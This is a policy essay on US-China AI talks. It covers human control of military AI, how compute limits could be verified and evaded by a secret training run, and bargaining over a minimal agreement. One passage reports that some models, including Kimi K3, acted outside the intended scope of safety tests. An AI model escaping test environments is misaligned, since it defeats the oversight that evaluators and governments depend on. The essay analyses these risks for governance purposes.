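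Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will rely on AI recommendations. American commanders would face the same temptation. If each side believes the other has shortened its approval process, both have a reason to shorten their own, and either could do so while keeping a person formally involved.

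### A cheap pledge and its possible uses

Agreeing to keep people in charge of major military decisions requires almost no concession from the two leaders because both already want it. No president wants a machine to start a war without him, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on firm command of its army. Sullivan said the Lima statement was not prompted by concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former State Department official, had called such an agreement "the lowest-hanging fruit" and expected conventional weapons to be "murkier".

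The Shenzhen understanding covers conventional weapons, but its wording is loose enough that neither military has to cancel anything. Hegseth can build his new command and Chinese officers can keep speeding up their decisions, as long as a person orders the major operations. Neither side has to share technology, and neither could easily prove that the other had violated the understanding.

The pledge could still be useful if officials build on it. Sullivan called human control of nuclear decisions "a good place to start". Military officers from both countries could discuss questions raised by the Shenzhen wording without revealing how their weapons work. For example, they could compare views on what each side's drones should do after losing contact, or on whether a person must approve any cyberattack on a hospital or power station. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how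 an AI error could start or prolong a war, and the two sides could work through some together with little trust.

It could also help officials at home who object to a badly supervised weapon, but they would need a written text to cite. A Pentagon lawyer can hardly block a drone by citing the Treasury secretary's television interview. A Chinese officer has even less to cite, because the Chinese government has not acknowledged any limit on military systems.

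The pledge might make an accident more dangerous. If Beijing believes a person is behind every major American action, it may mistake a malfunction for an order. The two governments would then need to use the incident channel to explain what had happened, with evidence the other side could believe. They could reduce this risk by agreeing that human involvement does not rule out accidents and writing that down along with the pledge. Trump and Xi could do so when they meet in Miami.

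## Checking whether promises are kept

Even with a written pledge on military AI, each government would have to work out whether the other was keeping it. David Sacks thinks Washington could not. He was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In September he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, saying that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Whether he is right depends on what the two governments promise.

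### Verification, trust and transparency

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, rather than relying on trust. Transparency means disclosing information about one's own conduct. If DeepSeek publishes a safety report, that is transparency, and American testers can verify the report by downloading the model and repeating the tests. Verification is also possible without transparency, since a satellite can photograph a data centre whose owner has disclosed nothing.

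A guided tour of a laboratory becomes an inspection if the visitors can pick a room at short notice and bring their own instruments. If the hosts choose the rooms, the visitors learn only what the hosts want them to know.

Before the September summit, Bessent called for "more transparency" between the two countries, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. Transparency may be enough for talks with a modest aim. Thorbecke, in The Korea Times, wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. A promise to hold back requires more than transparency. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, but only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

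No check gives certainty. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, considered verification good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification could miss a few hidden chips and still be good enough, but it would fail if a secret training run were discovered a year after it finished.

### Five promises

A promise can't be checked if it is too vague to break. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes this complaint about the voluntary accord that six American AI companies signed at the White House in September. The accord says what each company "should" do, and government lawyers would strike out that word because no conduct could prove the sentence false. Bessent's statement that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions has the same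 weakness. The table assumes that the two governments have agreed on clearer wording.

| Promise | Evidence a breach would leave | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Software and procedures inside the command system | The country's own officers and engineers, perhaps a spy |
| A human in major military actions | Records of orders and approvals, and sometimes a weapon's behaviour | The army that owns the weapon; its enemy sees only the behaviour |
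| Prompt incident warnings | Traces in the victim's network, and records of when the operator knew | The victim sees the traces, the operator has the records |
| Tests before release | The released model and dated test records | Anyone who can use the model; the developer and perhaps its regulator |
| A limit on training | Chips, buildings, electricity use and training records | Satellites, chip suppliers and power companies; the data centre's operator |

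Sacks is right about nuclear launch decisions. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed its leaders, and the Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s. Inspecting such systems would show an enemy how to disable them, so neither country would allow it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted before the Beijing summit that China will not even discuss the size of its arsenal.

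He is mostly right about conventional weapons too. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. An enemy might notice that a swarm reacts faster than any person could, but by then the fighting has begun. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a partial remedy in which an army would record who approved each attack and immediately deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. After a disputed attack, the army could open the record and show nobody had changed it. The fingerprint would not prove the record was true when the army made it.

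A failure to warn of an accident is easier to discover, because an intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers. The victim would still have to show that the other government knew and kept quiet. The public knows how slowly OpenAI reported the Medicare breach because the Australian parliament has the correspondence. A Chinese company's emails would probably not become public that way. If an accident never spreads beyond the laboratory, people abroad may never learn that a warning was due.

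Testing before release leaves better evidence. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that most new Chinese models for the public must pass official tests before release. Chinese regulators therefore have records they could show, though mainly on political and social risks. American testers who download an open-weight model could not prove that its developer had skipped a test, but they could find dangers that a proper test would have revealed. Chinese testers could not check closed American models this way.

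Someone also has to certify the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no institution in either country is clearly responsible for doing so for frontier models. A US executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities, but companies take part voluntarily.

### How chips could serve as evidence

A limit on training would apply to something physical, but the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, disagrees that this would make compliance easier to check. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", according to its *AI Dialogue with China*, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of its ability and a programme that obeys a treaty looks like one that breaks it.

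Compute is the best candidate for such a unit. Frontier models need many chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Sacks himself played down smuggling in 2025 by saying that server racks weigh two tons and that it is "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be", according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. His two remarks are compatible if he meant that Washington can find out where a chip is but not what it is being used for. Researchers are trying to find ways to verify both.

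Much of the thinking on how to check such promises goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a record of the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, check that the snapshots match the record, and re-run parts of the training. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

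Akash Wasil and co-authors compared ten methods of checking compliance in 2024 and grouped them by the access they require. A government can use satellites, customs data and whistleblowers without the other side's permission. It needs consent to inspect data centres or chip factories, and chips can report their location or use only with suitable hardware.

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and co-authors proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, a violation would go undetected about once in 64 attempts. In practice the layers would be less independent, because a government that controls a building can tamper with the devices and intimidate the staff at the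 same time. Baker and co-authors acknowledged that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in these and other proposals by three tasks: stopping violations in monitored data centres, steering new chips into such centres, and finding existing chips outside them. The proposals concentrate on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find chips outside monitored centres to fail soonest, because small data centres are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. They assessed only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which may be the larger obstacle in US-China relations.

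| Method | What it would detect | Main cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory to owner | Chips that disappear after production | Chipmakers and buyers must report | Partly possible with sales data |
| Watching construction and cooling equipment from space | Large new data centres | Low, and no permission needed | In use |
| Monitoring electricity | Large, steady power use | Access to grid data, and false alarms | Usable, with unknown error rates |
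| Timing replies from chips | Chips outside their declared region | Trusted servers nearby and software on the chips | Feasible, but not yet part of export checks |
| Auditing cloud providers | Customers who rent more compute than declared | Exposes business secrets | New |
| Recording a cluster's data traffic | Undeclared work on declared chips | Equipment at every site | Research stage |
| Re-running samples of training | False records of a declared run | Extra compute and access to secret code and data | Research stage |

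Counting AI chips is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Finding out who owns the chips is much easier than finding out where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites.

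Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but not what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can also use a lot of power for long periods. No published study has measured how often an inspector would mistake such work for AI training.

**Location checks** use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away, but a skilled thief might copy its secret key and answer from another machine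 near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as new to export checks but not invasive, since nobody has to enter the data centre or see what the chip is computing.

An inspector can detect large-scale falsification by re-running a small random sample of a training run. Suppose a developer divides the run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5 per cent of them. An inspector who repeats 60 segments chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the developer falsifies only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the inspector needs to repeat about 300 segments to bring it back to 95 per cent. Chips do not always round numbers the same way, so the inspector must also distinguish small rounding differences from fraud.

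None of this helps if the developer trains a second model on chips it never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all data entering and leaving a cluster as evidence of what its chips have done, but preventing the use of undeclared chips is also outside its scope.

### How many chips would a secret run need?

Suppose the two countries agree to tell each other about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California's law uses to define a frontier model. A Chinese or American developer then decides to train such a model in secret.

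Assume that it uses H200s, each with a peak rate of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs below the peak because chips wait for data, so assume 40 per cent of it. The developer wants to finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. It needs

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,500 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips with this processing rate draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the run would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as roughly 27,000 American homes. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

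| Secret run | Chips | Power | Above 10 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations on H200s in 90 days | 32,500 | 32 MW | Yes |
| The same on B200s | 14,300 | 20 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ operations on H200s in a year | 8,000 | 8 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ operations on H200s in 90 days | 3,250 | 3 MW | No |

The B200 row assumes that each chip needs about 1.4 times as much power as an H200. Using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work, as DeepSeek did for V3, could cut the number of chips by up to half. The developer could also divide the chips among four buildings of about 8 megawatts each, though it would then have to move large amounts of data between them.

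A new building for the fastest run would therefore be difficult to hide, and a watcher would probably see it during construction, well before training began. Acquiring the chips in secret would be hard too. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so the developer would need about 200 racks, weighing about 400 tons in total at Sacks's figure of two tons each. H200s would be easier to smuggle because they commonly come in servers of eight that weigh only about 130 kilograms.

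The developer could instead train the model in an existing, known data centre, using a third of its 100 megawatts and claiming that the chips were answering customers' questions. Satellite images would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would need traffic records or access to the machines. Traffic records could help reveal training because chips used for it usually exchange far more data with one another than chips that serve customers. If the developer declared the run but lied about its content, re-running 0.6 per cent of it to check would take 1,000 H200s about two and a half weeks.

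China could also find the 32,500 chips for the secret run without importing more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the chips Epoch AI could not trace to a company are attributed to China, and the run would need 3 per cent of them.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations can thus be partly verified today, but a limit of 10²⁵ is much harder to verify. The threshold that matters may fall as developers learn to do more with the same compute. On these assumptions, DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips would have drawn only about 2 megawatts. Satellites cannot reliably find a project that small, even though its result surprised many observers.

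### What the chip contest does to the evidence

American export controls already produce some of the records needed to check compliance with a training limit, such as the evidence that chip sellers must collect about foreign data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends treating export enforcement as a trial for future AI agreements. Location checks and audits of cloud providers would immediately help against smuggling, and governments would learn how well these methods work.

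Such a trial would test only half of an agreement, because only Washington would receive information. China would also want to see what American developers, which have far more compute than Chinese companies, do in their data centers in Virginia and Texas. American laboratories that fear distillation would not want to admit Chinese inspectors or let them re-run training that uses secret code and data. A jointly controlled cluster might protect those secrets during the check, but someone would have to build one that both governments trusted.

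The controls also give Chinese companies reasons to hide chips. A training limit would have to start with each side declaring its chips. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, which would expose their owners to American penalties and reveal the smugglers' routes to investigators. Washington could promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date, but members of Congress who want tougher controls would probably call that an amnesty.

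Chinese-made chips also make the count less reliable. TSMC's sales records do not cover chips made in China for Huawei, and Beijing regards Huawei's output as sensitive because it shows how well the controls are working. For now, American analysts can estimate that output from China's limited supply of chipmaking machines and memory. As the controls push customers from Nvidia to Huawei, foreign sales records become less complete.

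Hidden functions in chips are another concern. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a concealed way for outsiders to reach or disable it. Nvidia said its chips had none. Beijing had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But a government that depends on a rival's hardware has grounds for concern, and it cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of parts has no hidden functions. Adding software to reassure Washington about a chip's location therefore makes Beijing suspicious of the chip.

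Recording traffic outside the chip could ease this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a method designed to work even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. Both governments would still have to let the recording equipment into their data centres. Kimmel expects China to resist the openness that arms control requires, since China is trying to catch up. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

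### Promises that nobody inspected

In September 2015, the United States and China agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (quoted in Kimmel), but they provided for no inspections. Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the intent behind it. A hacker who stole the design of an aircraft engine might have been working for an air force, which the agreement allowed, or for a manufacturer, which it prohibited.

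Victims could still check the promise to some extent by looking for intruders. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But most of the fall came before the agreement, and American indictments and a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have reduced break-ins for a year or two, and the United States gave up little for it.

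Opponents of formal agreements cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships, with 525,000 tons allowed for the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and then built without restriction. The R Street Institute argues that by then the other navies had organised themselves around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

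Verification was not the main problem with the naval treaties. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan announced its departure two years before the treaty ended. The United States could have used that time to build, but it had not built all the smaller warships the treaties allowed, largely because Congress had not paid for them. There was some cheating. Italy, for example, built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the 10,000-ton limit. An observer could count the ships in a harbour but had more trouble weighing them. Similarly, a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

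The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports Sacks better. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history after signing it. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, just as a small training cluster can look like any other data centre. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, predicts the same outcome for AI. It expects American companies to obey the rules because their courts enforce them, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. This is an argument against signing a training limit without inspection, but it has little bearing on promises that would not require the United States to give anything up.

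Some promises leave a government much worse off than others if it complies and its rival cheats. An American president who keeps nuclear decisions in human hands loses nothing if Xi secretly does otherwise, because giving those decisions to a machine would not have made the United States safer. A country that sends honest incident warnings and receives few in return is somewhat embarrassed but no worse defended. Even the R Street Institute values the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which limited neither side's weapons. Sacks seems to accept part of this argument. In May he thought the two countries might agree on new cyber standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, although such standards could be as hard to check as the 2015 pledge.

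If one side broke a training limit, the side that kept to it could suffer a severe loss. One side might stop at 10²⁶ operations while the other trained a larger model in a data centre that supposedly served customers. The honest side might discover the breach only when its rival used the model. Neither government could prudently sign such a limit until it could inspect the other's data centres.

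## Why agreements tend towards the lowest common denominator

A government that cannot inspect its rival's data centres can still sign promises that would do it little harm if the rival cheated. Most such promises are modest, which is one reason to expect modest results from the US-China talks. This outcome is usually called the lowest common denominator, an agreement that goes no further on each issue than the less willing party would.

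### What the term means

A party's limit on an issue is the most it would accept if the other side accepted the same and gave nothing else in return. A lowest-common-denominator agreement sets each issue at the lower of the two parties' limits.

Such an agreement may also be a first step if it makes a further agreement easier, or an empty gesture if both governments would have behaved the same without it. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was probably a lowest common denominator, since it left out submerged submarines, but it was not an empty gesture, because captains changed how they sailed.

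The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is harder to classify. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceded that it may sound like an easy win, but called it the first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the statement changed neither side's policy. It could still be a first step if it led to the Shenzhen understanding, but there is little evidence that it did. Official talks on AI stopped after Lima, and a different American president reached the later understanding.

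In *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI?* (The Diplomat, 2024), Mathew Jie Sheng Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong called it "imperative that a lowest common denominator be sought". They proposed dividing the command of nuclear weapons into steps and requiring human control only of the steps on which both governments could agree. They thought a formal pact was highly implausible, and the Lima statement four months later was not a formal pact.

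### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting little from the talks has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can force either government to sign, so both must consent.
2. The two want different things on most issues.
3. Each fears that the other will gain more.
4. Neither can check most of the other's promises.
5. They can therefore agree only on harms that would hurt both and that cost neither much to prevent, chiefly extreme military ones.

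Each government has a limit on what it will accept, but that limit can move under pressure, as Washington's did when China restricted rare earths in 2025. Such pressure works less well for safety, because threatening to be careless with AI would backfire.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found that the two countries disagree about the role of the United Nations and about which values AI rules should reflect. Chan writes that Chinese companies, which have less compute, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that make users dependent, and social unrest.

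But the two countries' fears about AI are growing more alike. In The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that China's new safety framework lists self-improving models and models that break out of test environments as dangers, though listing them does not make them priorities. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was among those that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026. The countries differ more over who should watch for these dangers. Amodei wants an independent evaluator inside each laboratory throughout development, while Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms but have given no outsider such a continuing role.

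RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) disputes the third premise by citing the locks on nuclear weapons, and suggests that the United States may again want a safer rival out of self-interest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies this reasoning to alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. The think tank wants both countries to publish such research. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the results into open-weight models that are downloaded worldwide. It also claims that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage, which is doubtful, since alignment also makes a model more useful. The objection to the third premise is therefore sound for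 sharing warnings but weaker for sharing techniques.

The fourth premise matters less for promises that both sides would keep anyway, because nobody needs to check them. But these promises also require the least change from either side, so an agreement limited to them is likely to be modest, as the argument implies.

The end of the conclusion is the weakest part, because the premises give no reason to favour military harms over biological ones. A terrorist with a pathogen would hurt both countries, and neither would give up much by discussing how to prevent that. Conventional weapons even look like a poor subject for agreement. After Lima, the Center for AI Policy expected in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier than one on other autonomous weapons. Trump and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding on those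 other weapons, perhaps because it was vague.

### Limits from 0 to 10

In the following example, 0 means no commitment and 10 means the strictest one imaginable. The numbers are invented, though their order roughly follows what each side has said.

| Issue | American limit | Chinese limit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Warnings of AI accidents | 7 | 5 | 5 |
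| Exchange of methods for testing pathogen risks | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Publishing safety tests before release | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| A world body that oversees AI | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| A cap on training | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agreement can go no further than the lower of the two governments' limits. If Washington's limit on published tests rose from 7 to 10, the agreement would stay at 2, which is Beijing's limit. Advocates of more disclosure should therefore try to persuade Beijing, and advocates of a world body should try to persuade Washington. Advocates of a cap on training would have to persuade both.

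Limits can rise without any bargaining. If a Chinese hospital lost its records to a runaway American AI agent, Beijing's limit on warnings might go from 5 to 7, and the agreement would rise with it. Mythos seems to have raised both governments' limits in the spring of 2026. A modest agreement can also raise limits, though more slowly, and lead to a stronger agreement if officials learn from it that the other side answers their messages.

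Real negotiators do not know each other's limits and have reasons to understate their own. A government that would accept a 5 may claim that its limit is 2, hoping to be compensated for going further. The lower of the two stated limits may therefore be below the lower of the two real ones.

### Trades that beat the minimum

The table treats each issue separately. Suppose instead that the two sides trade concessions. Beijing raises its commitment to publish safety tests from 2 to 5, and Washington raises its commitment to a world body from 1 to 4. Assume that each extra point leaves the side that concedes it 1 unit worse off and the other side 2 units better off.

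| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Three more points on published tests | +6 | −3 |
| Three more points on a world body | −3 | +6 |
| Total | +3 | +3 |

Both countries are better off than at the minimum, although each has gone further on one issue than it would have for that issue alone. The trade works because each side values what it gets more than what it gives. If the giver also lost 2 units for each point, the losses would cancel out the gains. Differences in what the two countries want make a trade possible, although they look like an obstacle in the second premise.

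Washington has little interest in a world body, but it can offer access to chips, which Beijing also wants. Suppose the United States raises China's access by 2 points, and each point loses the United States 2 units and gains China 3. In return, Beijing goes from 2 to 5 on published tests, which, as before, gains the United States 6 units and loses China 3. The net gain is 6 − 4 = 2 for the United States and 6 − 3 = 3 for China. If the negotiators must leave chips out and Washington refuses a world body, published tests stay at 2.

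Separation still has an advantage, because a quarrel over chips is less likely to bring down talks that do not include them. Assume that the minimum agreements are worth 10 units to each side, so that adding the chip trade makes the package worth 12 to the United States and 13 to China. If including chips creates a probability *p* that a dispute destroys the whole package, Washington prefers the larger deal only if

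12 × (1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* < 1/6.

Washington would therefore do better with the minimum agreement if the risk were above about 17 per cent. China would tolerate a risk of up to 23 per cent, but both countries have to agree to the trade.

This calculation assumes that separate talks have no risk of collapsing over chips. If that risk is 10 per cent, they are worth only 9 units, and Washington should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent in the linked deal. The case for separation therefore depends on how well it protects the AI talks from chip disputes. That protection is probably incomplete, because the same two men lead the talks on trade and on AI, though the Shenzhen meeting did survive a new chip rule.

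Some trades would not need to involve chips. Around the beginning of September, China Central Television published conditions for the talks, which the Center for American Progress treats as a signal from Beijing. One condition was that any rules also bind American companies and include outside audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, so Washington could offer part of this while giving up little. Yeo and Jeong suggested an uneven exchange on nuclear weapons, in which the United States would put its whole targeting process under human control and China would require a person only in the final decision. They also saw that Beijing might refuse, because Washington had already promised human control on its own in 2022, so China would be making a concession in return for something the United States had already promised.

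### What the two presidents want

Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements, which needed careful management. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

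These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules set by an international body but accepts some that each government sets for itself. His administration already reviews certain models before release. It calls the process voluntary, while the Center for American Progress calls it effectively a secret licensing system. The process exempts Chinese open-weight models, so it restricts American companies more than their Chinese competitors.

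Xi wants international institutions for AI. In July he said in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization and an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Korea Times reports that China also backs two United Nations initiatives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* contrasts this with American policy, which is voluntary and puts adoption first.

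Xi has also called repeatedly for AI to stay under human control. The phrase suits both presidents, but they may mean different things by it. Kimmel warns that Xi's "secure and controllable" AI can refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. A Chinese official might use the term to mean relying less on Nvidia, while an American negotiator might take it as a concern about runaway agents.

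Neither president has asked for slower development. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Center, who took part in the Geneva talks, told WVIA that Beijing may see American worries about safety as a chance to keep selling its models worldwide while American companies hesitate. Given these stated positions, the two governments can easily agree on a general statement about human control, but not on a world body or a cap on training.

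### What former negotiators think is possible

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue. He took some topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' study of where the two countries agree, and others from news coverage of the planned talks. The experts scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and on value (its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

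| | Former US officials | Track II and AI safety experts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 7 | 6 |
| How Kimmel found them | His professional contacts | His professional contacts and their referrals |
| Experience | Official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden | Unofficial talks on AI safety |
| Feasibility | Above 50 per cent for only two topics | Higher than the officials' ratings on nearly every topic |
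| Value | Broad agreement that cooperation is valuable | The same, with a greater sense of urgency |

The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, which was the subject of the Lima statement, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the repairs, but that the work itself would need close cooperation.

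When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that current or coming models could enable; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. The former officials considered only two topics feasible, and the first three were not among them, so those three must have ranked highly because of their high value, the other group's greater optimism, or both. Kimmel recommends starting with these three because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide.

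The survey is useful because people who have negotiated with Chinese officials know how such talks fail. But its thirteen respondents came from one man's network and do not represent former officials or Track II experts in general. The former officials were all American, so the ratings show what one side thinks the other will accept. The Track II experts may be optimistic because they believe in their work, and the officials may be pessimistic because they remember their failures.

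In the article's text, Kimmel names the leading topics but does not give their average scores or explain how a scale from 1 to 5 became a percentage. If a 3 stood for even odds, a topic needed at least 22 points from the seven officials to exceed even odds, an average of 3.14. A topic with 22 points would have fallen back to even odds if one official had rated it a point lower. Kimmel wrote that the two topics "eked out" their result, so the division between them and the other ten may not mean much.

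### Who expects little, and who sees room for more

McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, said after the Washington summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship will allow. According to VOA, he reasoned that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. The German Marshall Fund's Dylan Welch expected little because the countries have different priorities, politics and business models, but he argued against giving up all expectations.

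Shortly before the summit, the Associated Press judged that any agreements "might be superficial but a possible start to something larger" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). It quoted Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, who considered a formal agreement nearly impossible but also unnecessary. She thought the presidents needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries".

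Others see more room for agreement, mostly on dangers outside the military. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with hacking, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and with failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that unofficial talks have already produced a Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. The Carnegie Endowment calls an exchange on how to test for new dangers, such as the ability to discover pathogens or evade human control, "delicate but doable".

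Several Chinese experts take a similar view. In essays that AI Safety in China summarises, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University rejects a "sweeping cooperation framework" as unrealistic. She favours technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to report incidents, partly because each side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add detail to the nuclear understanding and extend it to other nuclear powers. He also wants the two countries to assess terrorist misuse and loss of control over agents. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese* reports that in Washington at the end of April, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel which stressed that no country can manage AI's risks alone.

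Unlike these experts, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, speaks for Beijing. Before the May summit, he called for a "race to the top" on safety and for both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

The Center for American Progress is most hopeful about cooperation on loss of control. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to talk, because its first concern is to stay in power and a rogue AI system could cause nationwide chaos. The party probably fears a rogue system from a rushed American laboratory more than one from its own companies. The think tank therefore wanted Washington to brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face break-in, take their questions, and then ask whether they would discuss slowing development. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone limits on releasing models until the two sides have built some trust.

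Almost all of the optimists and pessimists want a short list of shared dangers. They disagree more about whether talking about those dangers will lead either government to restrain its own companies.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published a far more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, by which the group means AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Kimmel's summary, each country would declare its compute, and AI training would pause by 2029.

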